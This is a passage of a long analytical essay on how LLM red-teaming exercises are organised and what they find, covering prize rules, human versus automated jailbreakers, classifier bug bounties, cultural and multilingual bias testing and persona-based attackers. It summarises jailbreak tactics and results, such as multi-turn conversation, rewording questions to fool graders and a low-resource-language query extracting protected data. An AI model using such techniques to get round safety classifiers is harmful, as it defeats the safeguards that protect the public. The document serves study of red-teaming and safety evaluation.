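HackAPrompt gave shorter prompts more points but doubled the score for beating ChatGPT, which the organisers considered a harder target. The bonus could easily outweigh the penalty for length. In an example from Schulhoff and colleagues, a 500-token prompt that beat ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 scored 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points. (A token is a word or part of a word.) At the same difficulty, a 4,000-token prompt that beat ChatGPT would score 36,000, while a ten-token prompt that beat another model would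 score 29,970.

Entrants responded to both incentives. ChatGPT received 49% of the practice prompts, and FlanT5-XXL, which had its own $2,000 prize, received 41%. GPT-3 received only 10%, although the organisers had expected it to be the most popular target because it was the default and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. Prompts became much longer at times, probably because entrants discovered a technique that relied on length, and then shorter as entrants polished their submissions before the deadline. Prompt lengths in this dataset mostly reflect the competition's rules, so they are a poor guide to the length of real attacks.

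At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers changed the rules during the competition. They first required evidence of systematic failure, which frustrated hackers used to demonstrating a flaw with one example. The judges then added $50 bounties for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Competitors submitted many jailbreaks because they could mass-produce them, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. The security engineer who won the most money began with single jailbreaks and went on to document systematic failures. McGregor and colleagues think he wouldn't have persisted without the early payments. Small rewards may therefore be a good way to train newcomers, provided the number each person can collect is limited.

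Organisers can also pay for originality. At DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges. Such prizes discourage repetition, but the outcome depends on the judges' taste.

### Easy to judge or worth finding

Judging involves a similar trade-off in every exercise. HackAPrompt's entrants had to make a model produce a fixed phrase, so a computer could check whether an attack had worked. This avoided the disagreement seen in Anthropic's data. But the phrase was harmless, so the contest tested whether people could override a model's instructions, not whether they could get anything dangerous from it. Gray Swan used AI judges for instant decisions and let entrants appeal to human experts.

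The 2024 DEF CON judges read every report themselves and often faced difficult decisions. Some replies were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and others were illegal or taboo in one culture but acceptable in another. McGregor and colleagues think the judges managed partly because the hackers had such similar experience. A more varied crowd would have sent in more varied reports, which would have required more kinds of expertise to judge. An organiser who recruits diverse attackers but not diverse judges may end up rejecting the unusual findings those attackers were recruited to provide.

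### The average member, the best few or the spread?

In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the average entrant had about 31 breaks and the leaders had 924. Any one of the top five broke almost as many combinations as the entire crowd, and everyone else together could have added at most 44 more. If we count each combination as one vulnerability class, at least 98% of the 62,000 breaks were repeats.

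The organisers didn't know beforehand who the best attackers were, so they needed more than one. A competition is partly a way of finding good attackers, including people with no track record, like the newcomer who briefly led at DEF CON. The NIST exercise used its first round for this purpose, and Gray Swan offered its top ten entrants fast-tracked job interviews. However, the people who score best against a meal planner and a film guide are not necessarily the best people to test office software.

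The argument for a diverse crowd is that counting combinations hides differences in method and in what people look for. Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organise the 2023 DEF CON event, told ITPro Today that public exercises capture more diverse perspectives than the typical professional red team. An example from the following year supports her. Most hackers concentrated on getting past the model's safety filter, but one entrant with a background in policy research read the documentation and noticed that it seemed to present legal advice as an approved use. The model readily gave such advice, some of it false. More attacks on the filter would not have revealed this problem, which led the developers to change the documentation.

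One person is weak evidence, and a large crowd isn't always varied in this way. Anthropic's 324 workers didn't cover code, and the DEF CON hackers mostly pursued the same kind of break. I expect the best few attackers to matter most when the organisers have already listed the goals, and the variety of attackers to matter more when the organisers want to find goals they hadn't thought of. The exercises don't test this directly, because none gave the same open-ended task to a varied crowd and to a small group of its best members.

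Organisers could learn more by removing each person's attempts from the logs in turn, as with Ana and Chloe in the invented example, and checking which vulnerability classes disappear. They would need to record who made each attempt and group the breaks by method as well as by goal. To learn why certain people found something new, they would also need to collect information about those people's backgrounds, with their consent.

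## What do experienced red teamers and domain specialists add?

An organiser can hire experienced red teamers or domain specialists instead of opening the search to almost anyone. The two groups have different expertise. A skilled jailbreaker might get a model to answer a forbidden question about viruses without knowing whether the answer is right, while a virologist would know but might never get past the model's refusal.

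### Experienced red teamers against six programs

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) compared skilled human attackers with automated ones. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that carries out red teaming for clients. The great majority of the human attackers had tested at least three leading language models before the models were released. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity.

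The targets were four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, each with a different defence against jailbreaks. The red teamers had 240 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public test covering areas including misinformation, cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological harm. For each goal, one red teamer had up to 30 minutes in a chat window. If that person only partly succeeded, a colleague started again without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked each full success, and if it was rejected, a third red teamer tried. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o also had to classify the reply as harmful.

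Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks against the three defences whose models were openly available. The fourth, CYGNET, belonged to Gray Swan, so the researchers took its automated results from the paper that introduced it.

| Share of the 240 goals reached | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced red teamers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| All automated attacks combined | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% (earlier paper) |
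| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% (earlier paper) |

In the combined figure, a goal counts as reached if any of the programs reached it. People beat that figure by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three open defences. The gap on CYGNET looks larger, but the earlier paper may have used different settings.

Which defence looked stronger also depended on whether people or programs attacked it. CYGNET withstood programs better than RR did, but the red teamers broke it more often, so a developer who had tested only with programs would have chosen the one weaker against people. Using a variety of programs also helped. On DERTA, the six programs together reached 68.3% of the goals, although none reached more than 35.0% alone. They would have reached about 86% if their misses had been unrelated, but they tended to fail on the same goals.

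### Skill or conversation?

The comparison doesn't isolate the attackers' skill, because people could hold a conversation with the model while each automated attack had a single turn. Almost 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. If only the one-turn successes counted, people would have reached about 6% of the goals, averaged over the four defences. That figure understates what they could do in one turn, since they had no reason to finish that quickly. Still, the ability to hold a conversation could explain much of the gap.

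People could also choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies and send as many messages as they liked within the time limit, but two of the programs used information from inside the model that people couldn't see. The judging was slightly stricter for people, and GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved. People also cost far more than programs, so a comparison at equal cost might look different. Li and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that people are better attackers, and later contests have matched people against stronger programs.

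No beginners attacked the same models, so the study can't establish how much of the success came from experience, but the red teamers' comments give some idea of how it may have helped. The red teamers already had a repertoire of tactics, which Li and colleagues sort into seven categories, and they changed tactics when a defence resisted one. One person had relied heavily on one tactic against CYGNET, found that it hardly ever worked against LAT, and then found another that worked. Several noticed that fictional framing, usually dependable, was much less effective.

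The red teamers also noticed usability problems that a success rate doesn't measure. The RR defence made the model produce gibberish when a conversation touched on certain words, and one red teamer reported that this could happen after a question as ordinary as what doctors do. A program that only counts breaks would record that gibberish as a successful defence. Another red teamer thought all the defences were too strict for anyone to want to use them.

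Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. Each comes with the main tactic, the time taken and the red teamer's comments, so other researchers can study how skilled people attack. But the dataset contains no failed attempts, and Li and colleagues removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, partly to comply with export controls. The success rates in the main test imply about 685 successes, so at least a fifth are missing, largely from the subjects where specialist knowledge matters most.

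### Biology questions for people without biology training

Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test that depended more on subject knowledge. The red teamers attacked a version of Llama 3 that had gone through machine unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The defences in the main test were instead meant to stop the model from using such knowledge. The red teamers had to recover the answers to 43 questions from a biosecurity test.

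These red teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. Li and colleagues therefore gave them unlimited time, let them choose their questions, and ended the test after a total of 240 hours of work. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average. At that rate, succeeding on all 43 questions would have taken less than 15 hours, so the team presumably spent most of its time on failed attempts.

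People again did better than all six programs combined, by 25.6 percentage points, or 11 of the 43 questions. But they succeeded less often than against any of the four defences in the main test. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need experience in the field to recover highly technical knowledge.

That is plausible, but the two tests differed in too many ways for the lower success rate to show it. They used different questions and time limits, and people graded the biology answers by hand because GPT-4o's grading instructions didn't suit the subject. The defence also differed, and if unlearning had really removed some of the knowledge, a virologist couldn't have recovered it either. A fair test would give the same 43 questions to people with biosecurity training, which Li and colleagues left to future work.

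One red teamer's comment suggests another way training might have helped. When asked about viruses, the model sometimes seemed to get confused or to lie, and the red teamer couldn't tell which. A specialist might at least have recognised the false answers.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

When skilled attackers nearly always succeed, testers learn little from the success rate, but they can measure how long the attackers need. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to break one system and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break another released six months later.

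In the ten-minute search, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the figure leaves out the time somebody else had spent discovering it. In the seven-hour search, the expert had to invent a new method, and the figure leaves out the years it took to become an expert. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

Each figure also seems to describe a single search, and luck affects how long a search takes. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute, the lengths of two searches of equally strong systems would differ by a factor of *r* or more with probability 2 / (1 + *r*). For the 42-fold gap between ten minutes and seven hours, that probability is 2/43, or about 5%. The second system was probably harder to break, but on this simple model the true difference could be anything from about 10% to more than a thousandfold.

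The increase doesn't apply to every kind of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Later tests have concentrated on cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards. Penligent, a security company, reports that the Institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours.

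### Thousands of hours in a bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty in which Anthropic measured effort on a much larger scale. Participants tested a version of Claude guarded by classifiers, which are programs that block harmful questions and answers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. They included professors, experienced contractors and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

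Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a version of Claude without safeguards would give. Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six questions, but none contained answers to all ten.

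Anthropic estimated the effort by dividing its usage logs into blocks of time and counting the blocks in which each person was active. It then adjusted the totals using hours that participants had reported in a paid survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues say the true figure may be lower because participants may have overstated their hours.

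These 4,720 hours aren't comparable to the Institute's seven. The Institute counted one expert's time until success, whereas Anthropic added up the time of 183 people with very different levels of skill, who averaged about 26 hours each. They may have spent many of those hours rediscovering what other participants already knew. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests to Claude, so Anthropic couldn't have released it in that form.

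*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports red-team attacks on four more practical designs. The test now had eight questions, and a method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Messages sent by red teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million messages | Methods that answered all eight questions |
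|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 at half detail |
| One check on both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 at half detail |
| Quick check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | None at full detail |
| Final version, using signals from inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | None at half detail |

The first design worked much like the 2025 prototype, but Anthropic had set it to refuse only about 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. Red teamers found four methods that got the model to answer every question, which they said took an average of 27 hours to find. Much of the prototype's strength may therefore have come from refusing so many requests.

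Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and uncovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The final version has the lowest rate of such vulnerabilities in the table, but the numbers are small. If it were no stronger than the first design, red teamers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 messages, and they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

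Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. This is fairly direct evidence that outside attackers can find what a bounty's participants miss, although the tools and extra effort may have mattered as much as the experts' skill. The UK AI Security Institute has since introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs may increasingly depend on the tools available.

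### Choosing the right questions

In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, over 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest. A different set of questions could have made the same system look much stronger or weaker. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a malicious person would need answered. Choosing them requires someone who knows which steps in making a weapon are difficult and which are explained in textbooks.

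Specialists can contribute without attacking a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests consulting domain experts and holding workshops with cybersecurity specialists to identify the worst outcomes. A company can then work out who might cause them and which weakness that person would exploit. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice, argued that automated tools also need experts from different fields to supply the first set of problems, because a program has nothing to start from in a new field.

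Specialists may contribute most to coverage by adding goals to the list that attackers receive, since one important addition changes what everyone else looks for. Attackers who are given a list seldom test a harm that isn't on it, however skilled they are, and Anthropic's first crowd left out harmful code altogether.

### Would the answer help?

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. It scored 74.2% with neither, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing among four options. A person without scientific training could easily mistake a fluent but wrong answer for a serious break.

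The UK AI Security Institute similarly notes that its expert hours measure how long it takes to get a model to comply, not whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. However, the Institute found that its universal jailbreaks extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Some jailbreaks evidently reduce a model's accuracy much more than others, and judges have to check the answers to identify which ones do.

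In Anthropic's bounty, a language model graded each answer by comparing it with a list of points that an unguarded model tended to mention. Participants discovered that they could score well by rewording a question until it sounded harmless, or by getting very long replies that happened to include enough of the listed points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful reports had mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, and they believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. A specialist would probably have noticed this, though reading such long replies for 113 reports would have taken a lot of time.

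Oathout and colleagues describe a method for judging help with cyberattacks, in which graders ask what the user would still have to supply after reading the reply. Someone who receives an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target. Graders score the whole conversation, because several harmless-looking fragments can add up to a working tool. The score also depends on the request, so a working scanner is a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code but a critical one if the user named a target.

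When a model acts as an agent and builds something, Oathout and colleagues have cyber experts judge whether the result is dangerous. They used a language model as the judge when they tested six models on 1,849 written prompts. Expert time is scarce, and other researchers make the same compromise. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relied on automated detectors for unfamiliar kinds of harm, and acknowledges that telling whether the violations were really harmful would take specialised expertise.

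Specialists also have limits as judges. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended questions, experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models now score up to 60% higher than they did. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. A virologist may be very good at spotting mistakes about the viruses they work with without being a reliable judge of everything a model might say about biology.

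For this reason, the most convincing check may be to try the answer out. The Institute scored AI-written laboratory instructions out of ten for feasibility, then tested some of them in a laboratory. It also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. Such experiments directly measure whether a model helps a novice, but they are far too slow to run on every break.

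### Would specialists find more?

These exercises do not show whether a biologist, doctor, chemist or security specialist finds more in their own field than an experienced red teamer would. Li and colleagues had no specialist team, and Anthropic recruited a mix of people but did not report separate results for those who knew the subject.

Loose labels make it harder to tell what experienced red teamers and domain specialists each add. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by their participants' expertise, with nine under domain experts, four under expert red teamers, and one exercise in both groups. Anthropic's 2025 bounty appears to be among the nine, although Anthropic selected people for their red-teaming experience, and knowledge of weapons was not among its criteria. A comparison of the two groups would therefore partly reflect how the exercises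 were labeled.

Experienced red teamers and domain specialists may seldom work together. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners. Some had worked with biologists, social scientists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most red teamers employed by companies know little about law, history, ethics or other cultures. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, which leaves little time to bring in a specialist and explain how jailbreaks work.

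A fair experiment would need four groups: people with only attacking skill, people with only subject knowledge, people with both and people with neither. All four would attack the same model with the same goals, time limit and tools. Specialists who had not taken part would grade the answers without knowing who had obtained them. Comparing the groups would show how much each ability adds, and whether having both adds more than the two separate gains combined.

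The organisers should also pair some red teamers with specialists. The earlier probability model assumes that attackers search separately, so two people who each have no chance of finding a vulnerability still have no chance as a team. But a pair working together could find a vulnerability that needs the red teamer to get past the refusal and the specialist to recognise that the first answer is wrong and ask the right follow-up question. Attackers who work separately may cover a wider range of vulnerabilities, but they would miss any that need both kinds of expertise at once.

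## Do attackers' languages, cultures and personal experience change what they find?

Some of the knowledge that helps a red team comes from ordinary life. Someone who grew up speaking Thai knows which sayings insult women, and someone whose employers have looked down on them knows how those employers talk. Organisers who recruit people for such knowledge may believe that people of different backgrounds try different things, succeed at different rates, or judge the same output differently. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a group might attack in the same way as everyone else, with the same success, but notice harm in replies that others would consider acceptable. Data from Anthropic's first crowd can't show which claims are true, because nobody could link the workers' survey answers to their attacks.

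### Giving red teamers a grid to cover

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) directly tested the claims about success and judgement. In January 2024, 225 people living in the United States held 8,360 conversations in English with a chatbot, trying to make it break rules in a content policy. Anthropic had let its workers choose their own topics, but here a program wrote new instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with random values for the rule to break, how hard to push, and the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. The red teamer then chose a topic. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target. The 15 groups were four labels for race, three for gender, and eight combinations such as Black women.

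The instructions spread the attacks fairly evenly across these groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough of them. In the grid, the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men. Separate tests for race and gender would have missed this, because neither made a significant difference alone.

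To judge coverage, Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR's conversations with those from Anthropic's crowd, those from the 2023 DEF CON event, and real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. They took up to 4,000 from each source and sorted them by meaning into 20 clusters. The largest STAR clusters concerned gender stereotypes, racism and medicine, as the instructions intended. But STAR's conversations were no more spread out than the older ones. The three largest clusters held 56% of STAR's conversations, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The grid gave organisers more control over where people searched, but there is little sign that it made them search more widely. The comparison is also indirect, because nobody ran the same exercise with and without the grid.

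All three red teams largely missed what bothered real users. Two clusters, one about advice and the other about software and images, contained 44% of the conversations users flagged but less than 1% of the red teams' conversations. Users may flag a reply because it is unhelpful rather than harmful, and STAR's participants couldn't upload files, so the gap may overstate what the red teams missed.

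### Insiders and outsiders

For each target group, members of that group ("insiders") made half the attacks and other people ("outsiders") made the rest. Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read the explanations and gave another rating. The annotators were usually insiders too, but the researchers had outsiders rate some conversations for comparison.

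| | Insiders | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers who broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Annotators who saw a break of the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Annotators who saw a break of the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

The percentages are shares of conversations. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if insiders and outsiders didn't really differ.

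Insiders and outsiders got the model to break the assigned rule at about the same rate. Insiders seemed better at getting it to break any rule, assigned or not, but a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The gap might also reflect who judged the attacks, since the researchers asked only the red teamers themselves whether the model had broken other rules.

The two groups could have found different things despite their similar success rates. In the earlier example, three novices each found three vulnerabilities on average, but one of them added far more to the expert's finds than the others did. Weidinger and colleagues don't report how much insiders' and outsiders' breaks overlapped. The instructions also told everyone which rule to break and which group to target, which left less room for their backgrounds to matter.

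Insiders and outsiders differed more clearly as judges. Insiders would report about 90 more rule breaks than outsiders per 1,000 hate speech conversations. For the two rules together, insiders saw a break in 45% of conversations. The figure for outsiders is 30% in the paper's text but 38% or 39% in its tables, which fits the separate figures for each rule better.

Insiders and outsiders differed in what they objected to, not just in how strict they were. Insiders objected more often to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders objected more often when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more likely to think that a disclaimer made a reply acceptable. A panel with both kinds of judge would probably notice more than insiders alone.

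### Twenty people testing a stereotype about themselves

Later work has looked more closely at what insiders contribute and how the work can harm them. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Applicants had to describe how the stereotype had affected them, and the researchers turned away seven whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested they were at risk.

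Each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to express the stereotype. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, built a scenario around parents who only wanted tutors from prestigious universities.

The most common problem, which participants noted 35 times, was that a reply assumed regional students were inferior. In 17 cases, a reply contained prejudices the participant hadn't mentioned. Other replies treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the participant to overcome it. Participants consistently judged this advice harmful, although an outsider might have thought it sympathetic.

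Participants believed that outsiders couldn't have asked such probing questions, but the study had no comparison group to test this. They also judged whether their own attacks had succeeded. Those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49), which could mean that they attacked better or that they counted more replies as harmful.

Kim and colleagues also measured how participants felt before and after the task. Distress and negative feelings rose, with effect sizes of about 1, which psychologists consider large. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma (0.71), and their regard for their own group fell (0.47). Their personal self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or accepting the chatbot's remarks without question.

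Even successful attacks could distress participants, some of whom took the chatbot's insults as evidence of what society privately thought of them. One participant who failed at every attempt felt ashamed of having used painful experiences to get the chatbot to call regional students inferior. Yet 14 participants said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Without a control group, it isn't clear how much of the distress came from being the target and how much from reading offensive text. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants, so they don't know how long the distress lasted. They suggest counting a chatbot's good replies as achievements too, so that participants don't have to provoke an insult to succeed.

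### What English-only testing misses

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, test four language models for cultural bias in English and in a regional language. The experts had to write like ordinary users and avoid jailbreaks. Even so, 86% of the confirmed cases of bias took only one message to elicit, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

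Before the event, each country's experts chose the kinds of bias that most concerned them. India's experts added caste to the usual categories, South Korea's added physical appearance, and Vietnam's put geography first because of stereotypes about northerners and southerners. This is fairly good evidence that people from different places want to test different things, although no outsiders drew up lists for comparison. An English-language test could easily leave some of these out. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), a research survey, notes that caste stereotypes are prominent in India but never appear in English bias datasets.

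Annotators confirmed 67.2% of the replies that the experts flagged in regional languages, compared with 49.2% of those they flagged in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker in other languages, but warns that the experts' language skills and other factors could have affected the results. These percentages also leave out replies that nobody flagged, so they measure how often the annotators agreed with the experts rather than how often the models failed. In addition, IMDA's associates scored the English replies, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. That difference alone could produce a gap if people who know a culture notice harm that others miss.

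Some of the bias appeared in English but was hard to see without local knowledge. A participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the prisoner convicted of drunkenness an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matched local stereotypes. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* argued that being multilingual is not the same as being multicultural.

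Translating an English test is a cheaper way to check other languages. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten models in English and 78 languages with little training data. When a model's English reply was safe, its reply in another language was unsafe between 21.9% and 44.4% of the time on average. Some of these failures may be chance, since a second English reply to the same request might also have been unsafe. The measure also leaves out requests that got an unsafe English reply. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, so a red team can't assume that models are always safest in English. A translated test will also miss a harm such as caste prejudice if the people who wrote the English version didn't think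 of it.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second event, at which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. One participant needed about 65 minutes and 58 techniques to succeed against an app in English, while one simple question in Khmer worked immediately. This is only one example, but it suggests knowing the right language can sometimes make up for a lack of attacking skill. A skilled attacker who spoke no Khmer could perhaps have done the same with a translation program, if they had thought to try it.

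### Can invented people replace real ones?

Few red teams have access to people from 14 countries, and many don't consult users at all. The practitioners in China interviewed for *Organization Matters* rarely used research on users and gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. One tried to imagine how a user would behave. A language model can generate similar guesses about users on a much larger scale.

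Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, built a program that takes a harmful request from a standard test and has a language model rewrite it from the point of view of an invented person, or persona. Some personas are expert attackers with a profession, skills and a motive. Others are ordinary users with details such as age, religion, political views and wealth. The program can also write a new persona to suit the request. A language model then scores the new and current personas from 0 to 1 for how well they fit, and the new one replaces the current one if its score is at least as high.

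The researchers added personas to RainbowPlus, an automated attacker that varies requests by type of harm and style of attack. They tested the combinations on six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, all since surpassed by newer ones. The table gives averages across the six.

| Attacker | Success rate per attempt | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With a political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
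| With a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With a yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| With automatically generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With automatically generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Generated expert personas raised the success rate by almost half and made the wording slightly more varied. Ordinary-user personas produced the most varied wording but barely raised the success rate. Deng and colleagues suggest that motives make attacks more effective, while demographic details make them more varied. They call this explanation preliminary, and the expert personas had skills as well as motives, so either could explain the difference in success. The most successful persona, the historical revisionist, relied on historical framing, which was already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles, so it may have helped by making the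 program use a good tactic more often rather than by adding a new point of view.

The diversity score measures how few words the requests share, which is a poor guide to coverage because two requests with no words in common can exploit the same weakness. GPT-4o also both rewrote the requests for every persona and judged the results, so all the personas may share its blind spots. If they do, 50 personas would differ from one another much less than 50 people would.

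Deng and colleagues warn that personas only approximate human perspectives and can be stereotypical. One practitioner who tried the system thought most of the rewritten requests sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. Convincing surface details, such as names, can hide this problem because an auditor could easily mistake them for cultural understanding. Shrestha (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, studied 89,253 outputs from 12 models and found that translating the text and hiding the names made the original language much harder to identify.

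For this reason, Deng and colleagues also built an interface that lets people write the personas. A red teamer describes a person in their own words, gets back requests rewritten to fit that persona, and can edit them or ask for suggestions. Eleven practitioners tried it, and ten wrote a persona based on themselves. All were surprised by some of the rewritten requests. Those who edited more requests tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to succeed less often (−0.68). With only 11 people, these correlations are rough, but they suggest that much of the value came from human editing. Everyone had practised with two other methods first, so the study can't show that personas made them better attackers.

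Some practitioners held back when writing as themselves and went further when writing as an invented character. Using a character might reduce the kind of distress that Kim and colleagues measured, but it could also remove some of the first-hand detail that makes insiders worth recruiting.

### Labels and experience

Race, gender and nationality may be poor guides to people's experience when recruiting a red team. The participants in the Korean study all belonged to a group stigmatised for where they went to university, but two rated their discomfort with the stereotype at the lowest of four levels and two at the highest. STAR's grid of race and gender could not have captured that group. It would also have put people from all nine countries in Singapore's first challenge under the single label "Asian", although the challenge's experts had quite different priorities.

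Labels can still be useful. STAR matched insiders to the target group only by label, and the insiders still judged hate speech differently from outsiders on average. Labels also give organisers a simple way to notice who is missing from a team. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that the people a remark concerns should have priority in deciding whether it is offensive. This is a good reason to choose them as judges, but it doesn't show that they should also carry out the attacks.

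It makes more sense to ask attackers about their relevant experience, as Kim and colleagues did. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that people writing personas describe what a person does and has been through rather than what a group is supposedly like. They also recommend involving people with the relevant experience when the stakes are high.

Insiders can pass on some of what they know. Weidinger and colleagues point out that an organiser could replace "race" with "caste" in their template, and anyone could then follow the instructions. But someone first has to know to include caste, as India's experts did. It is less clear whether outsiders would then find as much as insiders. STAR's outsiders did about as well as its insiders at breaking the assigned rule, but they were Americans using American categories of race and gender, and they probably knew those stereotypes much better than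 they would know caste stereotypes.

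## How do automated attackers search, and why do they repeat themselves?

An organiser can also give written instructions to a program, which may make thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for a few. Those attempts are often nearly identical, because a program that gets better at attacking tends to settle on one kind of attack that works and repeat it. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore reveal very few classes of vulnerability.

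### The search loop

Most automated attackers repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes inputs, sends them to the target, and has a judge, usually another language model, score the replies. It then either keeps the best inputs and builds on them, or changes itself to produce more inputs like them. Attackers differ in the access they need and the feedback they use.

| Kind of program | Access | Feedback | What improves |
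|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | The target's parameters | How each small change to the input would affect the reply | The input |
| Search with a language model | The target's replies | Scores, often with the replies themselves | The input, draft by draft |
| Reinforcement learning | The target's replies and the attacker's parameters | A numerical reward for each attack | The attacker |

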